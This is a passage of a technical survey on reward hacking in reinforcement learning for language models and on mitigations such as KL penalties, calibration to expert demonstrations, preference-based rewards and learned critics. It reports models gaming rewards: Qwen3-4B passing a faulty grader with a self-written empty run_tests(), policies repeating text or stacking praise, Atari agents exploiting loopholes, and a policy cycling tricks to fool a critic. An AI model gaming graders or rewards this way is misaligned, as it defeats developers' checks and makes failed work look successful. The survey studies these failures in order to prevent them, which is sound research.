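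They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a faulty grader. The grader called a function named run_tests() and accepted a version the model wrote itself, even an empty one, so an exploit earned as much reward as a correct solution. The table averages results over four test prompts, one of which told the model not to hack.

| Training | Accuracy | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.5% | 0% |
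| Reinforcement learning without a penalty | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| With the ordinary KL penalty | 40.3% | 0% |
| With inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 37.6% |
| With the default-prompt penalty | 44.2% | Under 0.1% |

Inoculation prompting trains the model under a system prompt that openly permits the exploit, in the hope that the model will not use the exploit under other prompts.

The fall in hacking is too large to be chance, but the accuracy results are less certain. The ordinary KL penalty also eliminated hacking, so the new method's advantage over it is about 4 points of accuracy. With three training runs and 150 test problems, that difference is suggestive at best. The table compares the two penalties only at a weight of 0.05, and a lighter ordinary penalty might have kept more of the gain. In a separate test of the new penalty with weights from 0.01 to 1, hacking stayed at or below 0.7%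 under the four prompts, and heavier weights mainly reduced accuracy.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that a penalty under one prompt prevents hacking under another because it makes the policy less likely to try the exploit in the first place, so reinforcement learning has nothing to reward. Another of their experiments fits this explanation. They fine-tuned the same model directly on examples of hacking, under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." The examples supplied the exploit, so the model didn't have to try it first. The penalty still reduced hacking under other prompts from 69.5% to 10.7%, but the model hacked 74.2% of the time under the training prompt.

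The method should therefore work best against exploits that the starting model almost never tries, such as writing a fake test function. It is much less promising for length bias, because the starting model already writes long answers and a faulty reward can make them more common from the first step. The penalty also preserves the starting model's mistakes. A developer with a few expert demonstrations could first fine-tune the starting model on them and use the result as the frozen copy. The penalty would then keep the policy closer to the expert's behavior, though Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

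## Aiming for the demonstrations' score instead of the highest score

A reward model can give similar scores to two good answers that are worded differently. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, therefore compare responses with demonstrations by score instead of by wording. Their method, *reward calibration from demonstration*, trains the policy to earn the same score as the expert's response to the same prompt:

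$$r_{\text{cal}}(x,y) = -\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_d)\big)^2$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $y$ is the policy's response and $y_d$ is the demonstration. If the demonstration scores 4.0, a response scoring 2.0 receives −4, one scoring 4.2 receives −0.04, and one scoring 7.0 receives −9. Ordinary training would favor the response scoring 7.0, but calibration penalizes it more than the one scoring 2.0. This makes sense if a score far above an expert's is more likely to come from an exploit than from better work. The square also penalizes inconsistency. A policy whose scores alternate between 3.0 and 5.0 receives −1 every time, even though its average score is 4.0.

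The demonstration and the model's response have to answer the same prompt, because a score of 4.0 may be excellent for one prompt and poor for another. Subtracting one score from the other removes the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores.

A demonstration can reverse a mistake in the reward model. In the earlier example, the expert preferred answer A but the proxy reward scored B 1.39 higher, so ordinary training with $\beta = 1$ produced A only 20% of the time. If the expert supplies A as a demonstration, A receives a calibrated reward of 0 and B receives about −1.9, so the policy produces A 87% of the time.

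But suppose the policy could also write a bad answer, E, that the reward model scores the same as A. E also receives 0, and the policy writes each answer 47% of the time. A policy can also reach the target score by hacking. If its honest answers score 2.0 and padding adds 2.0, padding alone raises them to the demonstration's 4.0. Calibration limits hacking but cannot rule it out.

### Text likelihood and film reviews

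Rita and colleagues tested calibration on three tasks, using 7-billion-parameter Llama models and no KL penalty. In one task, the policy read the first 64 tokens of a Wikipedia passage and continued it. The reward was the average log-probability per token under a frozen Llama model, and the demonstration was the passage's real continuation.

Human text averaged a reward of −1.95, or a probability of about 14% per token. A policy that maximized the reward reached −0.19, or about 83%, by repeating itself. Given the start of an article about a stone house in Illinois, it copied the opening sentences over and over. The calibrated policy averaged −1.94. A 70-billion-parameter Llama chat model classified 33% of the calibrated policy's texts as human-written, compared with 20% for the starting model, 1% for the reward-maximizing policy and 73% for real articles.

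Calibration also kept the likelihood steady in texts much longer than the 320 tokens used in training. The starting model's texts became less likely as they grew longer, and supervised fine-tuning hardly helped. However, slightly lowering the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose likely tokens more often, required no training and did as well as calibration, with an average of −1.96 and the same 33%.

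Matching the likelihood of human text did not make the calibrated policy's text accurate. Its article about the house was fluent, but it said the builder himself was listed on the county's register of historic places.

In the second task, the policy continued positive film reviews from their first ten tokens, and a small classifier scored how positive the result was. The rest of each real review was the demonstration.

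| Training | Classifier's reward | Judged positive | Judged human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 2.01 | 94% | 73% |
| None (starting model) | 1.10 | 73% | 68% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.58 | 77% | 60% |
| Reward maximization, no KL penalty | 2.96 | 94% | 9% |
| Reward maximization, KL penalty of 0.1 | 2.52 | 94% | 74% |
| Reward maximization, KL penalty of 0.3 | 2.01 | 89% | 66% |
| Calibration | 1.97 | 93% | 68% |

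Without a penalty, the policy wrote strings of praise such as "beautifully brilliant, superbly brilliant". Calibration prevented this, but so did a KL penalty of 0.1, which did slightly better on both of the judge's measures. The policy trained with that penalty also earned a reward well above the demonstrations' reward, so quality did not peak at the score calibration aims for. Calibration's main advantage here is that it avoids the search for the right penalty, which took many training runs.

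### Summaries with the right reward and the wrong length

The third task was to summarize Reddit posts. Rita and colleagues took about 22,000 posts for which annotators had confidently preferred one of two summaries, and used the preferred summary as the demonstration. Anyone with preference pairs can get demonstrations the same way, though the preferred response in a pair may still be mediocre.

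The policy was Alpaca 7B, and the reward model came from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. The 70-billion-parameter judge marked each summary on whether it was good, accurate, natural and verbose. The last column of the table shows the sum of the differences between a policy's four marks and those of the demonstrations, so 0 is a perfect match.

| Training | Reward | Length in tokens | Distance from demonstrations |
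|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.14 | 40 | 0 |
| None (starting model) | 0.45 | 115 | 1.11 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.03 | 44 | 1.02 |
| DPO | 0.79 | 133 | 2.38 |
| DPO after fine-tuning | 3.84 | 128 | 0.67 |
| Reward maximization, no KL penalty | 5.64 | 95 | 0.75 |
| Reward maximization, tuned KL penalty | 3.92 | 136 | 0.77 |
| Calibration | 4.17 | 138 | 0.76 |
| DPO after fine-tuning, stopped early | 3.64 | 70 | 0.35 |
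| Reward maximization, tuned length penalty | 4.68 | 50 | 0.30 |
| Calibration on reward and length | 4.23 | 39 | 0.30 |

Calibration matched the demonstrations' reward almost exactly (4.17 against 4.14), but its summaries were more than three times as long as the demonstrations. The reward model evidently gives similar scores to summaries of very different lengths, so matching the demonstrations' score did not control length.

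Rita and colleagues then calibrated length as a second reward, with the demonstration's length as the target. They standardized the two rewards before adding them, since an error of 98 tokens becomes 9,604 when squared and would outweigh an error of a few points in the other reward. The average length fell to 39.4 tokens. An ordinary length penalty did equally well on the distance measure, but only after they searched for the right weight.

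Length was easy to fix because someone noticed the problem and a program can count tokens. Invented facts are much harder to score, and calibration does not restrain what nobody scores.

The supervised baseline may have been weak. Its summaries were the right length, but their average reward of 0.03 was below the starting model's, which is surprising for a model trained on thousands of good summaries.

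A more serious weakness of the test is that plain reward maximization did no visible harm. The judge rated 99% of its summaries good and 100% accurate, and they were shorter than the calibrated ones. Rita and colleagues suggest that the reward model was good enough to withstand the optimization. If so, calibration had no hacking to prevent in this task. It did prevent hacking in the other two tasks, but they rewarded likelihood and positive sentiment, which are obviously poor measures of quality. The experiments therefore do not show that calibration works when a policy over-optimizes a learned preference model.

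The judge is another limitation, since it rated 94% of the starting model's summaries natural but only 80% of the demonstrations. The distance measure also counts improvements as errors. For calibration on reward and length, 0.29 of the 0.30 distance comes from scoring higher than the demonstrations on being good, accurate and natural. Rita and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics are "highly biased by the prompts" and mainly useful for detecting extreme cases. The fall from 68% to 9% in the film reviews is such a case, but the difference between 0.30 and 0.35 in the summaries means little.

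### Setting targets with few demonstrations

Calibration needs a demonstration for every training prompt, and 22,000 demonstrations are far more than most experts could write. Rita and colleagues suggest filtering existing data or having a stronger model write the demonstrations. They also suggest, as future work, training a model to predict the score a demonstration would receive, which would provide targets for prompts without a demonstration.

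In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) built a similar predictor without expert data. They sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the starting model, scored them, and trained two models to predict the mean and standard deviation of the scores from the prompt alone. Adding about one standard deviation to the mean gives the 85th percentile, which represents a good response that the starting model can already produce.

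A developer with 100 demonstrations could combine the two ideas by measuring how many standard deviations above the starting model's average each demonstration scores, then using the average offset to set targets for all prompts. If the offset varies between prompts by about one standard deviation, 100 demonstrations would estimate the average to within about 0.1 standard deviations. Neither paper tests this. It would also lose one of calibration's strengths, because a predicted target cannot reverse the reward model's preference for B over A. When the reward model has that preference, the expert's answer scores below the policy's usual one, so an average offset would put the target too high.

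Some tasks need hardly any demonstrations. To train a model to be harmless, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference for every prompt. An expert could write a few such sentences in minutes. No such all-purpose answer exists for helpfulness, so they needed the predictor for that task.

### Rewards that level off

A target score also discourages the policy from scoring above the demonstrator. In the example where the demonstration scores 4.0, a response scoring 4.2 may be a real improvement, but it receives a slightly lower reward than one scoring 4.0. The target applies to the reward model's score, so the policy can still surpass the expert in ways the reward model does not measure, but calibration gives it no incentive to do so.

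A gentler approach lets the reward keep rising above the reference but level off. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues use $\log \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference score and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley-Terry formula. This is the log of the probability that the response would beat the reference. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability itself, $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, and calls the method Preference as Reward (PAR). The table compares the three rewards for a reference score of 4.0.

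| Response's score | Calibration | Log-sigmoid | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | −4.00 | −2.13 | 0.12 |
| 4.0 | 0.00 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 4.2 | −0.04 | −0.60 | 0.55 |
| 7.0 | −9.00 | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| 10.0 | −36.00 | −0.002 | 0.998 |

The log-sigmoid levels off at high rewards, which removes most of the incentive to improve responses that already score well. Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. With the raw reward and $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the odds of the second response relative to the first by about 10. With the log-sigmoid, it multiplies them by only 1.01.

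In experiments by Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, policies trained on the log-sigmoid beat those trained on raw rewards at every KL divergence, as judged by two models not used in training. They also relied less on two known shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional. Both parts of the formula were necessary. Subtracting the reference alone made no difference, because a constant for each prompt does not change the best policy. Using the log-sigmoid alone was worse than using the raw reward.

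Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* that measuring rewards relative to those of baseline responses substantially improved results in both human and model evaluations. They also found that the baselines reduced variance, so part of the benefit may come from steadier training.

Fu and colleagues compared several methods on Gemma2-2B, using reference responses sampled from the starting model. After one pass through about 33,000 examples, the policy trained on raw rewards had a length-corrected win rate of only 0.1% against the starting model, compared with 48% for the log-sigmoid policy and 71% for the PAR policy.

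The raw-reward policy was easy to beat because its KL penalty was only 0.005. In a separate test, raising the penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate. A method that rescales each reward relative to the lowest and highest seen so far won 67% without a reference, so limiting the reward's range may account for much of PAR's benefit. But a method that clipped rewards to within one standard deviation of their running average won no comparisons, perhaps because the limits rose along with the rewards.

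These win rates also come from a model judge. A later experiment used GPT-5-nano as the judge, and two authors checked it by labeling 200 pairs of responses. They agreed with it about 75% of the time. One preferred the PAR policy's responses in 70% of pairs and the other in 71.5%, close to the judge's 68.5%.

PAR did little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit was keeping quality high for longer, which makes it easier to stop training in time. Fu and colleagues suggest stopping when the reward levels off. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* warns that this can be too late, so it is safer to check quality with evidence kept out of training.

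A developer who has demonstrations can use them as the references in either formula. *Echo-N1* (2025) did something similar for empathetic conversation, using preferred answers from a preference dataset as fixed references. The reward was the estimated probability that the policy's response would beat the reference. Reward hacking began after about 4,000 training samples, compared with 3,000 when the policy trained on the raw score. Calibration should give stronger protection, at least against exploits that score well above the reference, because it penalizes them, whereas a reward that levels off is still slightly higher for an exploit than for an honest answer.

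### Letting the judge read the demonstration

Reducing a demonstration to one number discards nearly everything the expert wrote. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead show the demonstration to a model judge that compares two responses. They prompt the judge to check facts against the demonstration and to mark down material that goes beyond it. Such a judge could catch an invented fact in a response with exactly the right score.

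Shi and colleagues tested 11 open models as judges on five human-labeled datasets, mostly using reference answers written by GPT-4o. The judges agreed with the human labels 79.1% of the time with a reference and 73.7% without one. The gain depended largely on the instructions, since two older prompts that supplied the reference but gave little guidance on using it reached only 74.0% and 74.8%. Human-written references also helped stronger judges, including GPT-4o itself.

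They then fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on reference answers written by DeepSeek-V3. Each model then judged pairs of its own responses using the references, and was trained on those judgments with DPO. This raised the average score on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, by 20.2 points over fine-tuning alone. Most of that gain did not depend on giving the judge the references, since the same procedure scored only 5.3 points lower when the judge did not have them. The results were about as good as those from training with a strong reward model that had learned from preference data.

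This is probably a better use of expert demonstrations than matching their scores, especially for factual tasks. But Shi and colleagues did not measure reward hacking, and a judge that favors resemblance to one reference may penalize an equally good answer that differs from it. Their training references also came from another model, so they were not as scarce as expert-written references would be.

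### Stopping at a measured threshold

A developer can set the target by measuring the score at which quality starts to fall, instead of taking it from demonstrations. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) call this score the *proxy point* in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations using two rewards. One measured how much the model's reply overlapped with the wording of a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used the average of several other automatic text metrics as a stand-in for true quality.

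They first trained without limits to find the proxy points. Their best method then kept the policy as close as possible to the starting model while holding each reward's average at its proxy point $\theta_i$:

$$\min_{\pi} \; \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\,[r_i] = \theta_i \text{ for each reward } i$$

Training steers each reward's average toward its proxy point by adjusting the reward's weight. The weight rises while the average is below the proxy point and falls once the average exceeds it. The weight can become negative, and training then pushes the score back down. Unlike calibration, the constraint applies only to the average, so scores that alternate between 3.0 and 5.0 satisfy a threshold of 4.0.

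This method and a close variant gave the best results. Setting the thresholds 10% too high or too low worsened the results, and the right threshold for one reward depended on the other. Moskovitz and colleagues also tried a reward, much like calibration, that penalized the squared distance of each score from its proxy point. It did worse than the two best constrained methods, possibly because they had to fix its weights on the two rewards in advance. This is only weak evidence against calibration, which sets a separate target for each prompt.

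Measuring a threshold requires some access to true quality. Moskovitz and colleagues first used repeated training runs, and later a search within a single run that periodically evaluated the policy. Access to true quality is also needed when a system samples several responses and returns the best. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes an algorithm that finds the "hacking threshold" in this setting, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes that the algorithm relies on an independent reward signal. A developer with 100 expert labels could check 20 responses at each of five checkpoints, which is enough to detect a large fall in quality but not to place a threshold within 10%.

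*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) also applies thresholds when a model generates responses, without further training. Over 90% of responses scoring at least −12 on a harmlessness reward model were judged harmless, so the paper argues that there is little need to push the score higher. That percentage might be lower for a policy trained to reach −12, because the policy could reach that score by exploiting the reward model.

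Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, found a problem of this kind when they tested the constrained method on learned reward models. They used an 8-billion-parameter model as the gold judge and three smaller models as proxies. The constraint held the proxy reward near its threshold, but the gold reward kept changing. This is a concern for calibration too, because a policy can keep its score at the demonstration's level while the quality of its responses drifts.

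Dai and colleagues attribute over-optimization largely to responses unlike the ones the reward model learned from. When they compared new responses with the starting model's, the proxy agreed with the gold judge about 76% of the time if a response contained only tokens that were plausible in the reward model's training data. Agreement fell to 58% if it contained implausible tokens. Their method assigns the lowest possible value to implausible tokens and leaves other values unchanged. In their experiments, this made both the proxy and gold rewards rise throughout training. But the method relies on the reward model being accurate on familiar text, so it would not correct a bias toward length that the model learned from its raters.

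*IR³* (2026) limits hacking itself. It splits a learned reward into a clean part and a part associated with hacking, then increases the penalty on the hacking part whenever its average exceeds a ceiling. The clean part has no ceiling, so the policy can keep improving on it. This avoids the main drawback of a target score, but only for exploits that the split correctly identifies.

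## Learning one reward from demonstrations and preferences together

Calibration uses demonstrations to set a target but leaves the reward model unchanged. Demonstrations can also help correct the reward model, because if it scores an expert's answer below a worse one, that is evidence that the reward model is wrong. Developers can make this correction with *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from the expert's behavior, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds behavior that earns a given reward. The inferred reward should explain the expert's behavior by scoring the expert's responses above the language model's own.

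### Turning a demonstration into a preference pair

Many rewards could explain the same behavior, so the usual method picks the one whose best policy would have been most likely to produce the demonstrations. With the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, the direction in which to change the reward model's parameters $\theta$ is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{expert}}\big[\nabla_\theta\, r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{policy}}\big[\nabla_\theta\, r_\theta(x,y)\big]\Big)$$

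Each step raises the reward for the expert's responses and lowers it for the policy's. Once the policy produces every response as often as the expert does, the increases and decreases cancel and the reward stops changing.

To turn a demonstration into a preference pair, the developer has the policy answer the same prompt and counts the expert's response as the winner, so nobody has to label the pair. Suppose the expert writes answer A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, while the starting model writes each half the time. If the developer pairs their responses at random, A beats B in 45% of the pairs, B beats A in 5%, and the two responses are the same in the rest. The odds are nine to one, so a Bradley-Terry reward model learns a reward gap of +2.20, the same as it would from the expert's own comparisons.

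The losing answers have to be resampled as the policy changes. Suppose the starting model writes a bad answer, E, once in a thousand attempts. There is a 90% chance that E never appears in 100 pairs, in which case the data don't determine its score. If the reward model gives E a score of 9 when A has 2.20 and B has 0, a policy trained with $\beta = 1$ will write E about 62% of the time. More training on the original 100 pairs would not correct this, because E isn't in them. When new losers are sampled from the current policy, E becomes the most common loser and is never a winner, so training lowers its score.

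Drawing new losing responses from the policy takes none of the expert's time, but it treats every sample as a loser, even one that is better than the demonstration. Demonstrations alone therefore teach a policy to match the expert, and recognizing when it has done better requires judgments of its own attempts.

### Atari games with both kinds of data

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined demonstrations and preferences for nine games, without giving the policy the game score. An expert game tester supplied three to nine recorded plays of each game. The policy first imitated these, then trained on a learned reward while an annotator compared up to 6,800 pairs of 1.7-second clips from its recent play. In most runs the annotator was a program that knew the true score. Some runs also added 1,000 pairs in which a clip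 from the demonstrations was automatically labeled as better than a clip from the policy's first attempts.

The table gives average scores with all 6,800 comparisons and the automatic pairs. The last column compares learning from preferences with and without demonstrations.

| Game | Demonstrator | Trained policy | Effect of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | Not significant |
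| Breakout | 38 | 85 | Not significant |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | Harmful |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | Large gain |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | No progress without them |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | Not significant |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | No progress without them |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | Large gain |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | Possibly harmful |

Demonstrations helped most in games where a policy would otherwise find few rewards. Using a fifth of the demonstrations, typically one recorded game, improved performance significantly, and using half worked about as well as using all of them. Adding preferences improved on pure imitation in every game except Private Eye, where it seriously hurt performance unless the automatic pairs were included. In Breakout the automatic pairs lowered the score, because the demonstrator played badly and the pairs trained the reward model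 to give that style of play higher reward.

Ibarz and colleagues also took reward models from successful runs, froze them, and trained new policies on them from scratch. This never gave a significantly better result, even though a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. The new policies did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where they found loopholes and the predicted reward rose as the game score collapsed. When the reward model kept training alongside the policy, the annotator saw each exploit once it became common and marked it down, and the researchers found no persistent hacking.

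The protection came from fresh, accurate comparisons. The automatic pairs could not have provided it, because the losing example in each came from the policy's first attempts. Accuracy mattered too, since scores were clearly lower in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong when human contractors replaced the program. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors penalized deaths, although the game does not, and the policy became passive.

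### A single objective

Ibarz and colleagues used demonstrations mainly to train the policy. The standard method for language models does the same, using demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning and only preferences for the reward model. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, instead fit one reward to both:

$$\max_\theta \; w\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

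Here $\pi_\theta$ is the best policy for the reward $r_\theta$ under a KL penalty. The first term measures how likely that policy is to produce the demonstrations, the second measures how well the reward predicts the preferences, and $w$ sets their relative weight. When $w = 0$, the demonstrations do not affect the reward, as in the standard method.

The algorithm alternates between policy and reward. It first improves the policy by reinforcement learning on the current reward. Then it draws a demonstration $y_d$, a new response $y$ from the policy, and a labeled preference pair, and moves the reward's parameters along

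$$w\big[\nabla r(y_d) - \nabla r(y)\big] + \big(1 - \sigma(r(y_w) - r(y_l))\big)\big[\nabla r(y_w) - \nabla r(y_l)\big]$$

with prompts omitted. The preference part fades as the reward model learns to rank the pair correctly. The demonstration part keeps its full weight and cancels out, on average, only when the policy resembles the expert.

Li and colleagues prove that this procedure converges. Over $K$ rounds, the policy's average distance from the best one for the current reward shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, as does the average squared gradient of the objective, so four times as many rounds halve both. The proof guarantees that the reward reaches a point where small changes no longer improve its fit to the data, but this may not be the best possible fit. Even a reward that fits the data well will reproduce any bias in them.

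### Unbalanced data

The main argument for the joint method applies when one kind of data is scarce. Li and colleagues work it out for a choice between two responses. The standard two-stage method multiplies the odds from the demonstrations by the odds from the preferences, so noise in the smaller dataset affects the result at full strength. With equal weight on each item, the joint method adds the counts, so the larger dataset dominates.

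The first two rows of the table are their examples, in which the two responses are equally good. The last row applies the same formulas to the earlier case of 100 expert judgments and 9,900 proxy labels, except that the expert judgments are now demonstrations.

| Demonstrations of the first response | Preferences for it | True rate | Two-stage policy | Joint policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 6 of 10 | 50% | 60% | 51% |
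| 6 of 10 | 50 of 100 | 50% | 60% | 51% |
| 90 of 100 | 1,980 of 9,900 | 90% | 69% | 21% |

The joint method is clearly better than the two-stage method in the first two rows. It is much worse in the last row because adding up the counts is the same as pooling the data. The two-stage method does better there because it gives the 100 demonstrations the same total weight as the 9,900 proxy labels.

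The joint method is therefore well suited to two datasets that reflect the same judgment and differ only in size or noise. When the larger one is biased, the developer has to raise $w$, just as expert pairs needed extra weight in the pooled data. The two-stage method also has a weakness, at least in this idealized setting, because fine-tuning gives zero probability to any response that never appears in the demonstrations, and no later reward can raise that probability.

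### Language and robotics results

In one language experiment, Li and colleagues trained Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters on HH-RLHF. They used 10,000 preferred responses as demonstrations, and a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the results. The table shows the scores for the 1-billion-parameter policy.

| Method | 5,000 preference pairs | 10,000 preference pairs |
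|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Standard two-stage method | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Joint method | 1.17 | 1.19 |

With half as many preference pairs, the standard method lost 0.19 points and the joint method lost only 0.02. The joint policy also stayed closer to the fine-tuned starting model.

The gains were smaller with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, 208,000 demonstrations and 61,000 preference pairs. The joint method averaged 64.8% on six benchmarks, compared with 63.2% for DPO. Two variants that used less compute and had no separate reward model came within half a point of the joint method. One added a supervised loss to DPO, and the other added pairs that ranked demonstrations above the model's own responses.

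On RewardBench, a test of reward models, the joint reward averaged 72.6%, compared with 71.2% for an ordinary one. The whole gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 69% to 77%. The joint reward scored about a point lower on a set of deliberately tricky chat comparisons, the kind most relevant to reward hacking.

The simulated robots are a better test of what demonstrations add. The preference pairs compared poor movements with mediocre ones, while the demonstrations came from a well-trained policy. In the Hopper task, for example, the preferred movements averaged 3,025 points and the demonstrations 3,560. The standard method started from a policy already trained to imitate the demonstrations, but reinforcement learning failed to improve it. The joint method started from a random policy and still overtook the standard method. The comparisons between poor and mediocre movements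 evidently contained too little information about excellent movement.

Li and colleagues studied over-optimization most directly in a film-review task, where the true reward was a sentiment classifier. With 3,000 demonstrations and 1,000 to 3,000 preference pairs, their policy earned more true reward than the alternatives at almost every distance from the starting model. They take this as evidence that demonstrations can prevent reward hacking, but a policy can also hack a sentiment classifier, as one did in the calibration experiments.

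None of these experiments combined preferences from a biased rater with demonstrations from a better one. In HH-RLHF both came from the same annotators, and in the robot tasks the preference labels were correct even though the movements were mediocre. The results support adding demonstrations when preferences are few or cover only mediocre work. The experiments didn't test the case in the last row of the table.

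### Demonstrations without preferences

A developer who distrusts the proxy preferences could train on the expert demonstrations alone. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, show that supervised fine-tuning and inverse reinforcement learning then have different objectives. Fine-tuning minimizes the KL divergence from the expert to the policy, which is large when the policy gives little probability to responses the expert writes. Inverse reinforcement learning with a discriminator, a classifier that separates expert responses from the policy's, minimizes the divergence in the other direction, which is large when the policy writes responses the expert would not.

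Only the second divergence, the reverse one, penalizes exploits heavily. If a policy writes like the expert 60% of the time and exploits the grader the other 40%, each demonstration is 60% as likely as before, so the fine-tuning loss rises by only 0.51 nats. The reverse divergence has no upper limit when the expert would never write the exploit.

A perfect discriminator gives a response probability $D = p/(p + \pi)$ of having come from the expert, where $p$ and $\pi$ are the probabilities that the expert and the policy would write it. The reward $\log D - \log(1 - D)$ equals $\log(p/\pi)$. In the example with A and B, the rewards are ln(0.9/0.5) and ln(0.1/0.5), again 2.20 apart.

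In *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) avoid training a separate discriminator. As in DPO, they express the reward through the policy's own probabilities, so they can train with a simple classification loss. Relative to an earlier copy of the model, training raises the probability of demonstrations and lowers that of responses the copy wrote. They report better results than supervised fine-tuning and, on some mathematics, reasoning and coding benchmarks, than DPO, even though DPO had preference labels. The method is almost as easy to run as fine-tuning. However, the copy's responses don't reflect later changes in the model, so the developer has to replace the copy periodically to catch new exploits.

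### Why a reward may be easier to learn than a style

There is also a theoretical case for learning a reward instead of only copying. A mathematics problem can have millions of correct solutions that differ in wording and method. A model that copies an expert has to learn which of these the expert would write, but it only needs to know what counts as correct to answer correctly. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that when demonstrations are always correct, assuming a simple rule for correctness is strictly weaker than assuming a simple demonstrator.

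They also show that copying can fail under the weaker assumption. Suppose one candidate rule accepts only the answer "no", and another accepts both "yes" and "no". If the first rule is the true one, every demonstration is "no", which fits both rules. A policy that makes the demonstrations as likely as possible will say "no" to questions it has seen, but it could still say "yes" to a new one. A real language model would surely pick up the pattern, but the example shows that the demonstrations alone don't guarantee this.

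Their alternative gives each candidate rule an initial weight of 1. For each question, the learner gives the answer whose accepting rules have the greatest total weight, then sees a demonstration. It discards every rule that rejects the demonstration and doubles the weight of every remaining rule that rejects the learner's answer. As in a preference pair, the expert's answer counts as evidence against the learner's.

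The total weight never grows, because the learner's answer had at least as much support as the demonstration. But the true rule's weight doubles with every mistake. With 1,000 candidate rules, the total starts at 1,000, so the learner can make at most nine mistakes, even though nobody tells it when it is wrong.

The limit on mistakes is the base-2 logarithm of the number of rules, so it helps only when there are few rules. A reward with 45 parameters, stored at 32 bits each, gives a limit of 1,440 mistakes, which guarantees nothing to a developer with 100 demonstrations. The method also has to track every rule separately, and Joshi and colleagues have no practical version for language models. Still, their result suggests that a developer with few demonstrations should learn a very simple reward.

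### Critics that learn from expert answers

The most developed system for reasoning uses a much more complicated reward. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) trains one language model as both policy and critic. The policy reasons about a question and answers it. The critic sees that answer next to the expert's and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or calls a tie. The critic gets a reward for being right, the policy gets one when the critic picks its answer, and both get part of the reward for a tie.

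| Task (model size) | Supervised fine-tuning | Best method without a checker | Learned critic | Automatic checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown arithmetic (1.5 billion) | 40.7% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath problems (7 billion) | 42.3% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems preferred to the expert's (7 billion) | 5.9% | 5.9% | 25.0% | None exists |

The third column covers methods other than the learned critic. On Countdown, where the task is to make 24 from four numbers, the critic was almost as useful as a program that checks the arithmetic. The poetry result depends on GPT-5's judgments.

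The policy tried to hack the critic by cycling through a fixed set of tricks, returning to old ones once the critic stopped detecting them. Cai and colleagues therefore took half of the critic's training examples from a store of all the policy's past answers. Without that store, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the level of supervised fine-tuning. Training the critic on only the policy's latest answers was thus not enough. In the poetry task, rewards kept oscillating even with the store, though quality rose overall.

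### When the critic learns style

A critic can learn to distinguish expert answers from model answers without learning which are better. If the expert writes short paragraphs and the model writes bullet points, the critic can tell them apart by counting bullet points, and a policy trained on that reward will learn to write paragraphs. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes this objection to labeling all expert reasoning good and all model reasoning bad. It instead mixes the sources, labeling model reasoning good if it reaches the expert's answer and expert reasoning bad if errors have been deliberately inserted. Style then no longer predicts the label, though some of the model's reasoning will reach the right answer through faulty steps.

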